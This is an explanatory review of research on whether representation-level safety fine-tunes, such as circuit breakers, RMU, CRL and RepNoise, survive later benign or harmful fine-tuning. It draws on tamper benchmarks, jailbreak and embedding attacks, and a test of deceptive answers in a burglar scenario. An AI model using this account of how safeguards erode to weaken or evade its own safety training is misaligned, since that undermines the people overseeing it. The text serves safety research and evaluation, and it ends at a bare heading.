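# Do representation-level safety fine-tunes survive later benign fine-tuning?

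## What are representation-level safety fine-tunes, and what would it mean for one to survive?

A representation-level safety fine-tune updates a language model's weights to change its internal activations on dangerous inputs. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to producing text. Most safety training sets a target only for the text itself, such as a refusal when a request is harmful. Two representation-level methods from 2024 recur throughout the research. Representation rerouting, better known as circuit breakers, pushes activations on harmful content away from their original direction so that generation breaks down. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers activations on hazardous topics toward a random vector and aims to remove the model's knowledge of those topics.

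After a model is safeguarded, its makers, other companies and customers usually train it further, mostly on harmless data. Researchers call training on such data benign fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety tests often cover only the original model. Such tests may overstate how well the safeguard works.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which combines its input with weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The weights stay the same from one user to the next, but each layer's output changes with every input. That output is one long vector of numbers per token, called the hidden activation or the model's internal representation. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*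 (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as representing the current context and calls the representation that passes between layers by its usual name, the residual stream.

Many concepts, such as sentiment and truthfulness, seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *From Weights to Activations* and acknowledge that the correspondence may be only approximate or local. Even so, it gives a definite meaning to phrases such as "push the activation away from harmful content".

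Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains far fewer numbers. It keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r very small. For GPT-3, where d reaches 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two could be enough. With r = 2, a square matrix of that size needs about 49,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, BA can be added to W₀, which leaves a model with the same structure as the original.

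LoRA can hurt a safeguard even though it keeps the original weights fixed. For an input x, the layer now outputs W₀x + BAx, and BAx can offset whatever W₀x contributes, so the activations that the safeguard's weights used to produce may be gone.

### Where the training target sits

Output-level safety training includes preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and training on refusal examples, which raises the probability of a given response to a given prompt. The objective used with refusal examples doesn't specify how the layers produce the response, so many different internal arrangements would satisfy it equally well.

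A representation-level fine-tune includes the model's activations in the training objective. For example, the circuit-breaker method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) compares the model's activations with those of a fixed copy of the original model. Training pushes the two sets of activations apart on harmful text and keeps them close on ordinary text. This changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the change without doing anything at run time.

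Steering also works on activations, but it leaves the weights unchanged. While the model is running, the operator adds a vector to the activation at some layer, and the remaining layers process the shifted activation. Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting a path across it. When the operator stops adding the vector, the original behaviour returns. A steered model therefore has no trained-in change for later fine-tuning to undo, though a vector computed for the old weights may fit the new ones badly.

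The boundary is sometimes unclear. Lu and colleagues steer a fixed copy of a model to make it better at mathematics, then train a second copy to match the steered copy's next-token probabilities. This turns the effect of steering into a lasting change in the second copy's weights. But because the second copy is trained to match outputs, the method would count as output-level training by the definitions used here.

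### Why training rarely stops at release

Companies commonly customise the language models they use. Meta's guide to its Llama-2 models recommended fine-tuning them for particular products, and in 2023 OpenAI opened a service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a customer's own data. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) describes how such a service works. The provider first trains the model for safety, the customer uploads a dataset, and the provider fine-tunes the model on it and hosts the result. Because the provider controls the training procedure, though not the choice of data, it can take steps to protect the safeguard during fine-tuning.

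Open-weight models circulate without oversight, as Hossain and colleagues observe, so any durability their safety fine-tuning has must already be in the weights at release. Developers also retrain their own models, for instance to let a text model accept images.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues discovered in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* describes how they fine-tuned two models with output-level safety training for a single pass over popular instruction datasets, then measured how often a judge gave the models' answers the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale. After training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training the same Llama model on a dataset of questions about images raised the rate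 from 0% to 18.8%. Deliberately harmful data did far more damage, but the paper also raises the concern that developers could weaken a model's safety by accident, for example if a firm builds a tutoring chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never checks it again.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: a tension between being helpful and being harmless, and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill when it learns something new. Their experiments give a reason to ask whether representation-level safeguards survive benign fine-tuning, but they didn't test any.

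### Three senses of survival

In the plainest sense, a safeguard survives if the safe behaviour remains. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from output-level training. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 2.4% of harmful requests, down from 6.2%, so the safe behaviour survived. After full fine-tuning on the same number of examples from the same dataset, the model answered 75.4%.

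One can also check whether the internal change remains. Circuit-breaker training pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward a right angle with the original model's activations on the same text. If a hospital then fine-tunes the model on discharge summaries and the activations on harmful text are still close to that right angle, the internal change has survived, regardless of what the model writes.

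In the remaining sense, which concerns knowledge, a safeguard meant to remove an ability completely survives if that ability stays hard to bring back. In one version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied CUT, an activation-based unlearning method closely related to RMU, to Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. They did not test the effect of later benign fine-tuning. If a few hours of training on unrelated text returned accuracy to 60%, the removal would have failed in this sense, even if the model refused every dangerous request.

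A safeguard can pass one of these tests and fail another. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training until it answered none of their harmful requests. After they fully fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, it answered 59.6% of those requests. When they decoded the activations layer by layer, the signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but a stronger signal for compliance had overtaken it. Much of the internal basis for refusal had therefore survived, although the model no longer reliably refused. Conversely, a model may retain hazardous knowledge that its answers do not reveal, so Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to look for such knowledge in the activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

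### Attack success rate and the recurring test sets

The usual measure of behaviour is the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a judge, normally another language model, marks each response safe or unsafe. The ASR is the share marked unsafe. Despite the name, many of these tests use plain questions that make no attempt to trick the model.

One common source of requests is HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibited in their policies. It was first published with 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. Results on it may not be comparable across papers, because Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the maximum harmfulness score, while Guo and colleagues used a different judge and labeled each response safe or unsafe.

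StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, combines 313 forbidden prompts in six categories with a scoring method of its own. A refusal scores zero. Any other response gets the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response that does not refuse but earns 0.5 for specificity and 0.25 for being convincing therefore scores 0.375. Souly and colleagues designed the score this way because earlier judges often treated any non-refusal as a success. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated harm relative to human raters by 0.48 on the same 0-to-1 scale. The distinction matters for circuit breakers because they can turn a harmful answer into gibberish, which a search for refusal phrases would count as a breach because it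 contains no refusal.

*The WMDP Benchmark* introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a knowledge test whose published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four choices, so chance is 25%, and the goal is for an unlearned model to score near that. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related material, because publishing the dangerous material itself would defeat the purpose. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since a model might know the facts and be unable to put them together.

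### Two expectations

There are reasons to expect a representation-level fine-tune to outlast refusal training. Qi and colleagues thought their results suggested that safety training makes only surface-level changes. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that output-level training gives the model a refusal state but leaves its harmful states accessible to anyone who gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers disrupt those harmful states directly. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method cut the average attack success rate across a range of attacks, including some not used in training, from 38.1% to 3.8%. If fine-tuning on harmless data mainly disturbs the last step, from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, then a safeguard that acts earlier in the process should be less exposed.

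One reason to doubt that these safeguards survive is that the intervention is small. Zou and colleagues train their circuit breakers through LoRA, and Li and colleagues' CUT updates the weights of only three layers. Both methods change weights that later training can change again. The robustness figures for circuit breakers don't show whether the safeguard would survive this, because they come from attacks that left the model's weights unchanged. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including a Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers, under attacks that could change the weights. For every model, they found some form of tampering that raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while largely preserving general ability. This is a worst case from a search that included deliberately harmful training, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer's data would do. Such data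 contains no harmful requests, so it doesn't directly train the model to answer them. It can damage the safeguard only by changing weights or activations on which the safeguard also depends.

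## How do these methods change a model's internal activity?

Each method below trains a model to lower a loss, a number computed from the model's activations, its outputs or both. Training constrains only what the loss formula includes, so anything else about the model can change. In the formulas, for a given text, h is the original model's activation and h′ is the activation of the model being trained.

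### Circuit breakers

Representation rerouting uses two sets of text. Zou and colleagues built the harmful set by having a language model without safety training write harmful requests and answers. The retain set contains text the model should handle as before. It consists of ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added examples of refusals to this set.

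A well-trained model refuses harmful requests, so it may never enter the internal state that the training is supposed to change. Zou and colleagues addressed this by deleting some of the requests from the training data and keeping the harmful answers. The model then processes a harmful answer as if it had already started giving one.

On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h, h′))

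The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so training stops turning the vectors apart once they reach a right angle. On retained text, the loss is the distance between the two activations, ‖h − h′‖.

The weights on these two losses change during training. At step t of T, rerouting has weight α(1 − t/2T) and retention has weight αt/2T. Rerouting therefore starts at α and retention at zero, and both finish at α/2. For Llama-3, α was 10 and training took 150 steps, about 20 minutes on one GPU. Zou and colleagues computed the loss at layers 10 and 20 and added LoRA matrices to every linear map in layers 0 to 20. Higher layers kept their original parameters.

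The rerouting loss constrains little besides the angle between the model's new activations and its original ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vast number of directions lie at a right angle to any given vector, and all of them satisfy the loss equally well. The loss also doesn't constrain the length of the activations, and Zou and colleagues observed that they often became much longer once the circuit breaker took effect. It doesn't specify what text the model should produce either. A circuit-broken model produces gibberish because its later layers receive vectors they can't use.

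Before any further fine-tuning, circuit breakers reduced attack success on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 as well as on Llama-3. Mistral's average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. On Llama-3, an attack that writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue worked 84.9% of the time without circuit breakers and 3.3% of the time with them. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00), but its refusals of harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

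### Contrastive representation learning

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that the circuit-breaker loss has no term to separate harmful activations from benign ones and none to group the harmful ones together. Their method, CRL, adds both with a triplet loss, which requires one item to be closer to a second than to a third by at least some margin.

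Let m′ be the average of the new model's harmful activations in the current batch, and let d be a distance that mixes straight-line distance with cosine. The two main terms are

L_harmful = max(0, d(h′, m′) − d(h′, h) + margin)

L_benign = max(0, d(h, h′) − d(h′, m′) + margin)

The harmful term pulls each harmful activation toward the group average and away from its position in the original model. The benign term keeps each benign activation near its original position and away from the harmful group. A third term penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities on benign text.

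Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 benign samples from UltraChat and 10,000 harmful ones from two public collections that include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They took the harmful activations from layers 20 to 31 and trained rank-16 LoRA matrices for 1,100 steps.

They also tried a version with harder examples. They inserted a small module, trained to push the model into harmful answers, at a random layer between 0 and 20, and drew 30% of the harmful activations from the model with the module in place. They tested the result on Llama-3-8B with an attack that optimises the vectors entering the first layer instead of choosing words. By StrongREJECT's scoring, the attack succeeded on 29% of requests against circuit breakers and 5% against CRL with the harder examples. The judge from the HarmBench test suite gave 90% and 76%, probably because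 it often counts a response as harmful based on its first few words, even if the rest is incoherent. The gain was smaller on Mistral-7B, where the StrongREJECT figure was 41% for circuit breakers and 34% for CRL without the harder examples.

CRL constrains where harmful activations end up more than rerouting does, but only relative to other activations. The harmful group can sit anywhere far enough from the old harmful activations and from the benign ones, and its average shifts throughout training. Once both margins are met, the two triplet terms are zero and no longer affect training.

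### RMU

RMU gives the activation an exact destination. Before training starts, the method draws a random vector u of length 1, whose entries are all non-negative, and keeps it for the whole run. The loss, from *The WMDP Benchmark*, averages over the tokens in each text:

L_forget = average of ‖h′ − c·u‖² on hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h′ − h‖² on ordinary text

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

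The number c sets the length of the target vector. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, chose a long target because their experiments suggested that unusually long activations from earlier layers are hard for later layers to process. For Zephyr-7B, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reused these values in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* when they combined RMU with their own method.

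RMU training takes little compute because it computes the loss at a single layer, ℓ, and updates only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. Li and colleagues took the hazardous text from biology papers and a filtered crawl of GitHub, and used Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles, as the ordinary text. They had also collected retain sets on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retained text was unlike the hazardous text, since closely related text could teach the model the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

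RMU, like the related method CUT, reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to close to chance (31.2%), while the model's overall score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, slipped only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its scores on the MMLU sections for virology and computer security dropped sharply, because nothing in Wikitext distinguished hazardous virology from introductory virology. RMU also worked on a larger model, Yi-34B, where hazardous biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7%.

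The choice of target is somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced u with a vector associated with truthfulness, and the models still lost the hazardous knowledge while scoring higher on a test of truthful answers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes two other targets. One is u scaled to the length of the original activation. The other is the original activation plus a random vector, so it still contains the activation it is meant to disrupt.

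RMU constrains the activations at layer ℓ more than rerouting does, because it sets both their direction and their length. It doesn't change the weights of the layers above ℓ, so if later training moved the activations at ℓ back to their original values, those layers would process them as they did before RMU.

### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, wanted a safeguard that reaches every layer. They designed RepNoise against people who obtain a model's weights and deliberately train it to be harmful. Its loss has three parts:

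L = L_stability + α·L_noise − β·L_ascent

L_stability is the usual next-token loss on harmless answers. L_ascent is the same loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training makes those answers harder to predict. Rosati and colleagues compute L_ascent at each layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations. L_noise compares a batch of harmful activations with a batch of random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions match.

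The noise term is meant to make activations indistinguishable from noise, so that they carry no information about the text that produced them. It doesn't guarantee this because it compares whole batches, and a batch of activations could be distributed like Gaussian noise while each one still encoded its own text.

The method needs paired data, with a harmful answer and a safe answer to the same harmful question. Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for Llama-2-7b-chat and acknowledge that such data is costly to collect. Their paper's main equation and pseudocode attach α and β to opposite terms, so the published settings, 1 and 0.001, don't show whether the noise term or the ascent term had the larger weight.

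RepNoise's protection seems to depend on changes to the model's early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers while applying RepNoise, it gave no protection against harmful fine-tuning, whereas freezing layers 20 to 31 made little difference. On harmless text, RepNoise constrains the model's activations less than rerouting or RMU does. Its stability term depends only on the model's output, so the activations behind a harmless answer can change as long as the answer stays likely.

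### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap fine-tuning targets deception rather than refusals. The main test in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) puts the model in a house with a burglar named Bob. Both want to steal the same expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks the model where the object is, and the answer counts as deception if it points him to the wrong room.

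The training data consists of pairs of prompts. In one, the model has the goal of stealing the object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two activations:

L = average over entries of (a_self − a_other)²

Here a is the output of the attention component, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. Carauleanu and colleagues measured it at layer 19 in Mistral-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-27B and layer 57 in the 78-billion-parameter CalmeRys. They trained LoRA matrices on the attention component's query and value projection matrices. The idea is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so it should answer Bob honestly if it processes his request the way it processes its own.

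Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.3% in Mistral, from 100% to 9.4% in Gemma and from 100% to 2.7% in CalmeRys. Asking the models to be honest had made almost no difference. The effect didn't always carry over to new situations. In a treasure-hunt scenario, Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time, although the two larger models, Gemma and CalmeRys, stopped entirely.

This loss is the least constrained of the group. Both activations come from the model in training, with no frozen copy and no retain term, so the loss doesn't fix the value they converge on. Shrinking both to zero would minimize the loss but make the layer's attention output useless. That didn't happen. MT-Bench scores hardly changed in Mistral and fell by less than half a point in the larger models, which could nearly always still report where Bob believed an object to be. But in Gemma, the gap between the activations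 shrank only in the attention components. Across the feed-forward components, the other main part of each layer, the average gap stayed at 0.527 even as deception fell sharply. The result of a check on whether the change had survived later training would therefore depend heavily on which components were measured.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training deliberately disturbs a model's activations and trains the model to behave safely anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues treat the model as a stage f that turns a prompt x into activations and a stage g that turns activations into text. They need a harmful answer r and a safe answer s for each prompt. Training alternates between two steps.

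In the attack move, the weights stay fixed and an optimiser searches for a vector δ, no longer than a set limit ε, that lowers

−log P(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(s | f(x) + δ))

Lowering this expression makes the harmful answer likely and the safe one unlikely. In the defence move, δ stays fixed and training adjusts the weights to lower the same expression with r and s swapped. A separate term, computed on UltraChat without any disturbance, preserves ordinary behaviour.

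To make Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B resist jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, only at the prompt tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used its own version of the method, which trained rank-64 LoRA matrices in the attention and feed-forward components for 500 steps. It took 16 search steps to find each δ and limited δ's length to 6.

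In latent adversarial training, the attacker looks only for the harmful answers in the dataset. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this restricts the range of behaviour the model learns to resist, and it proposes an attacker that needs no target answers. The loss scores only text, so it sets no target for the activations. By the definitions used here, latent adversarial training is therefore output-level training, even though it intervenes inside the model. When it is combined with RMU, however, the target is an activation, because the loss pulls the activation toward c·u while the disturbance is chosen to restore the hazardous knowledge.

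### A small example of drift

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the original model produces (3, 4) on some harmful text. Circuit-breaker training moves it to (4, −3). The dot product of the two vectors is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so their cosine is 0 and the rerouting loss is at its minimum.

Suppose a customer then fine-tunes the model on harmless data, and the weight changes happen to add 0.3 times the original vector, or (0.9, 1.2), to the activation. The activation becomes (4.9, −1.8). Its dot product with (3, 4) is 7.5 and its length is about 5.22, so the cosine is 7.5 / (5 × 5.22), or about 0.29. The rerouting loss would also be about 0.29, but the customer's training doesn't include that loss, so nothing pushes the activation back.

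The same update would have had less effect on a longer activation. If training had moved the activation to (40, −30), which is also at a right angle to the original, the update would have produced a cosine of only 0.03. The extra length that Zou and colleagues observed may therefore give circuit breakers some protection, though only by accident, since the loss doesn't reward length. The update's direction matters too, because subtracting 0.3 times the original vector would have left the loss at zero. The example shows that drift can undo rerouting, but not that harmless data pushes activations back toward their original direction, or that a cosine of 0.29 is enough to bring harmful answers back.

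The same gap exists in RMU, CRL and self-other overlap. Their losses measure activations at the current weights, and a low loss there doesn't limit the loss after a small change to the weights. CRL's margin keeps harmful activations some distance from their old positions, but it doesn't provide that limit either, because a small change to the weights can move an activation a long way.

Latent adversarial training is a partial exception because it trains the model on a neighbourhood of activations. If later fine-tuning shifted the activations at layer 8 by less than ε, the layers above would already have been trained on shifts of that size, including the most harmful ones the attacker could find. This protection assumes those layers stay the same, but fine-tuning normally changes them too.

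RepNoise is an exception because its derivation considers later training. Rosati and colleagues start from an estimate of how likely later training is to move the model from its released weights to harmful ones, and they argue that removing information about harmful text from the activations makes this less likely. The loss they compute still uses only the current weights. Their argument also concerns training toward a harmful goal, so it doesn't directly cover drift from harmless data.

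Other methods target drift more directly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that much of RMU's training signal runs along the main directions in which activations vary, where changes are easy to reverse, and it modifies the loss to work along the minor directions instead. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts RepNoise with Vaccine, which addresses the size and direction of the drift itself. Some methods also simulate later fine-tuning while installing the safeguard.

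## Do circuit breakers and related refusal safeguards survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Few researchers have fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on harmless data and then checked whether it was still safe. The broadest comparison is TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues retrained models with five published safeguards, along with the undefended model they were built from. Most of the safeguards gave little protection after further training. After retraining on harmless data, CRL, the contrastive method that groups harmful activations together, kept a modest advantage over the undefended model.

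### How the benchmark works

All five safeguarded models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the methods' developers released, so a faulty reimplementation can't explain a poor result. The safeguards are representation rerouting, CRL, latent adversarial training, ReFAT and TAR. ReFAT trains the model against a simulated attack that removes its internal signal for refusal. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training.

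The control is ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. It is "undefended" only in that it has no extra safeguard.

Two of the benchmark's nine kinds of tampering use harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Both train on 1,350 examples from BookCorpus, a collection of books. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, a search program called Optuna runs 40 trials with different settings. The trials vary the learning rate (from 0.000001 to 0.001), the maximum number of training steps (from 16 to 1,024), and the prompt format (one of three). LoRA trials also vary the rank of the added matrices, from 8 to 64.

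After each trial, the benchmark tests the model with StrongREJECT, which scores the harmfulness of its answers to forbidden requests from 0 to 1. It also uses MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten choices per question, as a proxy for general ability. Optuna uses the results so far to choose the next settings, aiming for the highest StrongREJECT score. Hossain and colleagues then discard every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10% of its starting value, and report the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score.

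The defended and undefended models are each trained with the settings that make that model most harmful, so the comparison shows how harmful each can become. The cleanest control would train both models identically, and a safeguard might do better or worse under those conditions.

### Why the cap on lost capability matters

A search for the fine-tuning settings that maximise harmfulness can select a badly damaged model if it doesn't limit capability loss. When Hossain and colleagues used Optuna to maximise harmfulness under full fine-tuning without such a limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to harmful requests but be unable to give much real help with them.

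The cap also makes the harmless trials more realistic. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents and finds that it has lost two-thirds of its score on a general test will probably discard it and try again with gentler settings. MMLU-Pro seems to be a fair proxy for broader losses in ability. Among a range of tampered models whose MMLU-Pro scores dropped by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

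But the cap can also exclude runs that a customer would accept. Hossain and colleagues found a possible example while checking another defence, CTRL, which rewrites training data. Fine-tuning on CTRL's benign data without the rewriting also caused a large fall in MMLU-Pro, because the model kept repeating the reasoning and answer from a worked example in the prompt. A company that wanted a model to sort customer emails might never notice this fault, but the benchmark would exclude the model however many harmful requests it answered.

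The cap is also stricter, in absolute terms, for models that start out weak. Llama-3-8B-Instruct begins at about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro and may fall to about 0.41, which is about 25 more wrong answers on the 560 questions the benchmark uses. The TAR version begins at about 0.18, so it is allowed only ten more wrong answers. With a margin that small, luck on a few questions could decide whether a trial counts.

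### What happened after harmless training

After the worst runs of harmless fine-tuning, CRL had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26 across full fine-tuning and LoRA, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. A score of 0.35 could mean that 35% of the answers were fully harmful, or that 70% were harmful but only half as specific and convincing as they could be. CRL's lower score is equivalent to nine fewer fully harmful answers per hundred requests, a reduction of about a quarter.

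This is limited evidence of survival. Each average combines only two numbers, one per kind of fine-tuning, and the scores measure safety after fine-tuning, not how much it changed. If CRL made the model safer beforehand, its score could rise as much as the undefended model's and still end up lower. A lower final score is useful in practice either way, but only a smaller rise would show that CRL resists change.

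CRL might last longer than rerouting because of how it was trained. Simko and colleagues trained it for about seven times as many steps as Zou and colleagues used for their Llama-3 circuit breaker, and they set targets at more layers. A change spread over more layers might take more training to undo. No one has tested this explanation, and the two methods differ in several other ways.

Hossain and colleagues do not single out any other safeguard for lower harmfulness after harmless training. They conclude that the defences generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering, though CRL and TAR brought partial improvements. That conclusion places rerouting, latent adversarial training and ReFAT among the defences that failed. But it covers harmful as well as harmless training, so it is less direct evidence about harmless training.

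This result is disappointing because circuit breakers ought to hold up well under harmless fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues found that, before any later training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 12.4% of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, and the circuit breaker cut this to 1.2%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, which refused much less often to begin with, the rate fell from 57.8% to 4.9%, which suggests that a working circuit breaker can stop most harmful answers even when the model's refusals are weak. If harmless fine-tuning weakened the refusals but not the circuit breaker, the model would start to answer harmful requests and then break down into gibberish. StrongREJECT gives gibberish a low score, so the model with the circuit breaker should have scored well below the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues' overall conclusion suggests that it didn't, most likely because the fine-tuning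 damaged the circuit breaker too.

After malicious fine-tuning, CRL did no better than the undefended model, and both averaged 0.85. TAR lowered the worst score across all the tests from 0.88 to 0.76. An earlier abstract from Hossain and colleagues described CRL, under the name Triplet, as a leading defence, but the 2026 conference version of the paper omits that description.

CRL was designed to resist jailbreak prompts and attacks on the model's input vectors, not to survive later fine-tuning, and it does resist those attacks. When Hossain and colleagues made their own version for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of one automated jailbreak method fell from 15% to 5%. A safeguard can therefore work well in the model its developer releases but lose most of its effect after a customer fine-tunes that model.

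### TAR's cost and RSN-Tune's null result

TAR's gain came with a large loss of general capability. Hossain and colleagues measured an MMLU-Pro accuracy of about 0.18 for the TAR model before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for both CRL and the undefended model. Random guessing would score 0.10. About 8 percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes TAR as preserving benign capabilities, though it reports a smaller loss on the easier MMLU test, where accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

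Such a large loss of ability makes the safety score hard to interpret. StrongREJECT gives more points to specific and convincing answers, so a less capable model gets a lower score even if it refuses no more often. Hossain and colleagues saw this effect in small Qwen3 models, which looked safer than larger ones mainly because their harmful answers were worse. TAR's lower scores may partly have the same cause. Few customers would choose a model that had lost more than half its accuracy, so results for this form of TAR provide little evidence about whether a practical safeguard can survive fine-tuning.

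Of the methods in the benchmark, RSN-Tune (robust safety neuron tuning) comes closest to being built for ordinary customers, because it is designed to stop harmless fine-tuning from weakening refusals. It identifies "safety neurons", individual units in the network that are consistently active on harmful requests, excludes any that also matter for general tasks, and trains the rest on examples of refusals. The idea is that later training on ordinary tasks will mostly change the neurons those tasks use and leave the safety neurons alone. RSN-Tune selects neurons by their activity, but it is an output-level method because its training target is refusal text.

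Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that their version of RSN-Tune lowered StrongREJECT scores after harmless fine-tuning. They got the same result with the original code, so a mistake in their version is a less likely explanation. The method might still do better on other models or with other data, but these results are evidence against the idea that storing refusals in neurons that ordinary tasks don't need is enough to protect them.

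### The worst setting and the typical run

A search over fine-tuning runs on harmless data can look for the one that makes the model most harmful. If that model gives harmful answers and still has most of its general ability, then harmful data isn't necessary to produce an unsafe, useful model. The search can't show how often this happens, because customers choose settings to do well on their own task rather than to maximise harm, and most of them never measure StrongREJECT.

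Whether a model stays safe can depend heavily on the fine-tuning settings. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had output-level safety training, on 100 Alpaca examples. The model stayed safe after LoRA but answered most harmful requests after full fine-tuning. A search over settings that reported only the worse run would correctly show that fine-tuning can make this model unsafe, but it would badly mislead someone who used LoRA.

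Taking the highest of 40 scores also exaggerates the danger slightly, because some of the highest scores are high by luck. If all 40 settings had a true score of 0.20, and random variation in the model's answers moved each measured score up or down by about 0.03, the highest would be about 0.26 on average. This inflation matters less when comparing two models, because it affects both scores, than when reading 0.35 as the harmfulness a customer should expect.

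Fine-tuning on harmless data could still produce a value above 0.35, because forty trials could miss a worse combination and the searches used only BookCorpus, which trains a model to continue prose. Many customers train on questions paired with helpful answers, which teach the model to do what the user asks. Qi and colleagues found that such data weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, so it could damage circuit breakers more than books do. It could also do less damage, because it resembles the ordinary conversations on which Zou and colleagues trained the circuit-broken model to keep its activations unchanged.

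To estimate the risk for a typical customer, a researcher would have to sample the settings and datasets that customers use, fine-tune a model with each, and report the full distribution of scores. The 40 trials from an Optuna search can't serve as that sample because Optuna runs more trials on settings that look harmful. A random search over the same ranges would be better, though it would still include learning rates that few people would choose for full fine-tuning.

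The worst case matters more to someone who publishes a model's weights than to a company that runs a fine-tuning service. The company can keep customers away from the most damaging settings by choosing the learning rate and number of steps itself, but the publisher has no control over either. If one benign fine-tune in a thousand came close to the worst case and people made 10,000 of them, about ten unsafe models would result without anyone intending it. It is therefore reasonable for the publisher to plan for the worst case, even if nearly every user is unaffected.

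### Other tests of the same safeguards

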